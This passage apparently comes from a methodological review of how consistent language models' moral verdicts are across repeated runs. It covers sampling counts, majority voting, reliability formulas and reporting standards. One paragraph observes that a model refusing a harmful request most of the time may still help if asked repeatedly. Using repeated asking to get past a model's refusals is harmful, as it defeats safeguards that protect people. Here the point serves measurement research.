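Here d is the difference between the two ratings, as a fraction of the scale, and s describes how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other as d changes. Suppose a model rates pushing the man 4.5 out of 10 and leaving him alone 5.5, so that d is 0.1. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s is 0.03, and the curve predicts that it will choose to leave him alone 97% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, s is 0.23, and the prediction is 61%. All the models ran at temperature 1, so temperature doesn't explain the difference.

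Opus 5 is not necessarily overconfident in this example. Someone who thinks one option is slightly better should choose it every time, since choosing the other option 39% of the time would not make the decision more modest. A consistent verdict misleads only if a reader takes the consistency as evidence that the case is clear. A model can avoid this by answering each time that it would leave the man alone but that the decision is close.

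Consistency also affects a population when many decisions come from one model. In the most evenly split kidney pair, 53% of people's choices favoured one patient and 47% the other. If hospitals asked 1,000 different people, each kind of patient would be chosen some of the time. If they all asked one perfectly consistent model, the same kind of patient would lose every time.

In the scenarios used by Hosseini and colleagues, about two-thirds of people gave the kidney to the patient with no unhealthy habit, while most models repeatedly chose to decide at random. The models also rated choosing based on the habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Because the models are consistent, they disagree with most people systematically. This is good if patients should not lose treatment because of past habits, but if responsibility should count, the models repeat the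 same error in every case.

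## What does a split among repeated verdicts reveal, and how many samples are needed?

Suppose a model answers the footbridge dilemma 20 times, with 12 "No" and eight "Yes". A researcher could treat the eight "Yes" answers as noise around the model's real verdict and take more samples until the majority is clear. Or they could treat the split itself as the result, meaning that the case is close for this model.

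The counts alone can't show which reading is right, because a model with a p of 0.6 would produce the same counts under either one. The second reading would gain support if a split also predicted something else, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the story changes.

### Does a split predict a fragile verdict?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on the 200 everyday conflicts that each model had judged 15 times. They used the first verdict as a reference and calculated the normalized entropy of the other 14. Then they counted how often the model's verdict on edited versions of the story differed from the reference. If the entropy had included the first verdict, an odd first answer would have raised both figures.

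The correlation between entropy and changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives higher correlations, from 0.37 to 0.71, but the paper describes no analysis that produces them, so the lower range is the one to use. The fitted curves predict that, depending on the model, 15% to 25% of verdicts change at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. These rates look too high for small edits alone, which changed 7.5% of verdicts, so they probably also include changes caused by the retellings and the added persuasive remarks.

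The result fits the finding that people are less stable on harder cases, but noise alone could produce the increase. On the five-verdict scale, an entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2 between two verdicts, so two answers to the same unedited story would differ 3% of the time. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, so they would differ 45% of the time. The edits must therefore explain most of the changes at low entropy, but they need not explain any at high entropy. The researchers could check this with their existing runs by treating the second run as an answer to an edited story and calculating the entropy from the remaining 13.

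Results from the reasoning models are better evidence that some cases really are close. On conflicts where these models often rechecked their conclusions, different models agreed on 25% of verdicts, compared with 82% where they rarely did. If the rechecking were only noise within one model, we would not expect other models to disagree more about the same stories.

A unanimous set of answers is weaker evidence that a case is clear. A model that gives a verdict with probability 0.7 at temperature 1 gives it with probability 0.89 at the 0.4 used here, so it would give that verdict 14 times in a row a fifth of the time. Unanimity also doesn't show that a verdict will stay the same when the model gets new information. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 22 models judged scenarios before and after the researchers added a morally relevant detail, such as turning a stranger into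 a relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule, and those that had rarely broken it before shifted about as far as the rest. Some of these shifts may be good judgment, since the new details could matter.

### How many runs does a verdict need?

If the aim is to find the model's usual verdict, the number of runs depends on p. A majority of three gives the usual verdict when at least two of the three answers do, which has this probability:

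p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The same reasoning works for any odd number of runs. The last column gives roughly how many runs a researcher needs for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

| p | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 25 runs | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 69% | 270 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% | 65 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 98% | 15 |
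| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

The values in the last column are approximately 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)². At a p of 0.51, this gives about 6,800 runs to identify a lead too small to matter. When a majority is that hard to find, the split is more informative than the majority verdict.

Published recommendations for the number of samples are averages over easy and hard questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers to a question was better. There were 29 questions, two of them about ethics. A majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, and the most variable questions needed 15. The less common verdicts made up 13.6% of answers on average, but the median was only 4% to 6%, so one run would have been enough for many questions. Even 50 runs are too few when a model gives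 one verdict 55% of the time, because they will tie or favour the less common verdict more than a quarter of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from a preference for whichever came first.

Larsen made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests, using the majority label of 20 answers as the standard:

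| Answers sampled | Majority matches the 20-answer majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

If a single answer had the same 92.5% chance of matching on every request, a majority vote of three would have matched about 98% of the time. The actual rate was only 95% because the variation is concentrated in a few requests on which the model's answers are almost evenly split, and voting helps least there. The measured rates are also slightly too high, since Larsen drew the small samples from the same 20 answers they were compared with. Those 20 answers came from four different temperatures.

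A plan that needs fewer samples is to ask every question five times, then keep sampling only those with split answers. All five answers will agree 59% of the time when p is 0.9 but only 9% of the time when p is 0.6, so this plan would miss few of the items with a 60–40 split.

Estimating the size of the split takes more runs than finding the leading verdict. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p from n runs is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. When p is 0.6, the margin is 21 percentage points for 20 runs and 5 points for 400. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure on 78 moral dilemmas, read token probabilities directly for models that expose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were not available, so the study used 20 runs at temperature 1 instead. Twenty runs per dilemma can be enough to estimate an average over 78 dilemmas, but they give only a rough estimate for any one of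 them.

### Averaging ratings

For ratings, the natural summary is a mean, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability:

R(k) = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of a single rating and k is the number of ratings averaged. The questionnaire of hard dilemmas in the earlier example had an r of 0.20, and averaging 16 runs would raise the reliability to 0.80. The questionnaire that ranged from murder to giving directions had an r of 0.80, and averaging four runs would raise it to 0.94.

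*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models without labelled data, applies the same formula to panels of different models acting as judges. The formula assumes that each rating's errors are independent of the others, which is often false for panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of about 0.44, nine judges provide only as much information as two independent ones.

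Repeated draws from one model version are independent, so their average converges as more are taken, but it converges on the model's usual answer, including any bias. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both a question and its opposite in 83% of Huang's cases, and the majority of 1,000 runs would still be "no".

### The ceiling set by unstable human labels

Researchers often score a model by how well it matches people's answers, but those answers vary too. If a model can't predict when a person will depart from their usual verdict, it does best by giving that verdict every time. In the earlier example of someone who says "No" 90% of the time, this would match 90% of their answers on average. A model that also says "No" 90% of the time, varying independently of the person, would match only 82%. Taking the majority verdict across several runs could close that gap.

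The ceiling for a whole test is therefore the average modal share of the people who supplied the labels. It was 86% to 88% on the three hard kidney pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. A reversal rate of 14%, as in the sacrificial dilemmas, puts the ceiling between 86%, if the reversals come from a few undecided people, and 92%, if everyone is slightly noisy. The ceiling is lower for a single verdict that has to match everybody, because people also disagree with each other. On the kidney pair that divided people's choices 53 to 47, a single verdict could match at most 53% of them.

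Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices between kidney patients, then compared the error rates for stable participants with those for participants who changed both their answers to repeated questions and their apparent priorities. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group for a small neural network trained separately on each person, and 5 points higher for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. (The paper's introduction gives these differences as "5–16%", but they are percentage points.) The gap was smaller for GPT-2 partly because it predicted everyone less well.

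Part of this link is built in, because people whose choices a simple model captures poorly were more likely to be placed in the unstable group. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. For three of the four sessions used for training, predictions for the unstable group became less accurate the further in time the new questions were from the training session. A change in priorities would produce that decline, whereas random error would limit accuracy by the same amount however much time had passed.

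So a researcher who wants a model to copy a person's moral judgment has to decide which verdict to copy. If the person's verdicts vary because of noise, the majority verdict is a reasonable target. If the person has changed their mind for good reasons, the latest verdict is better, because a majority over all sessions could preserve a view they have given up. Researchers can't tell which has happened from choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues suggest also asking people for their reasons.

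### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote gives the same "No" whether a model answers "No" 11 times out of 20 or all 20 times. It also hides rare answers that may matter more than common ones. A model that helps with a harmful request 10% of the time gets the label "refuses", but someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Larsen calculated that, among requests a model had fulfilled at least once in 20 attempts, the median needed only two attempts. Similarly, someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a moral choice may eventually get its approval, even if it usually disapproves.

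With more than two categories, the most common verdict can conflict with most of the answers on whether someone is to blame. Suppose a model blames the narrator of a story in 40% of runs, the other party in 35% and nobody in 25%. The most common verdict blames the narrator, although 60% of the answers clear them. The type of disagreement can also differ between models. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, when edits changed a model's verdict, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or back in 28% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5 72B.

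Forcing a verdict can also hide indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) argues that a person's indecision may reflect an unresolved moral conflict and not just noise. It found that models expressed indecision much less often than people, although most of the newer models tested by Hosseini and colleagues preferred to decide at random. When the only permitted answers are "Yes" and "No", a split across repeated runs may be the only visible sign that a model is undecided.

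### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the count of each verdict on each item. From "12 No, 7 Yes, 1 refusal", a reader can calculate a modal share of 60% and a flip rate of 54%, or 63% and 49% without the refusal. A reader can't calculate either pair of figures from the label "No" or from an average over 100 items.

The number of runs should count only repeats of exactly the same prompt. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* collected 60 answers per scenario, ten for each combination of three wordings and two orders of the options. Stating the number of wordings, orders and repeats, as the study does, lets readers separate noise from the effect of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recommend reporting the form of the question alongside the model's uncertainty. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 23% of verdicts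 on unedited stories changed.

To identify the respondent, readers need the model's name, its dated version if there is one, and the dates of the requests, which help to reveal an unannounced update. They also need the settings, including the temperature, any top-p threshold, the seeds and the amount of reasoning allowed. For models run on a researcher's own machines, the hardware, software version and batch size matter too, and Larsen lists all of these.

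Labelling a model's responses as verdicts can introduce errors of its own. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature to label responses, and it gave different labels to the two texts in 0.4% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of pairs from Qwen2.5 7B. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5's labels varied on 81 requests, and for at least nine of these the labelling was the only cause. A study that uses a model to label verdicts should therefore report that model's settings too, and label some texts twice.
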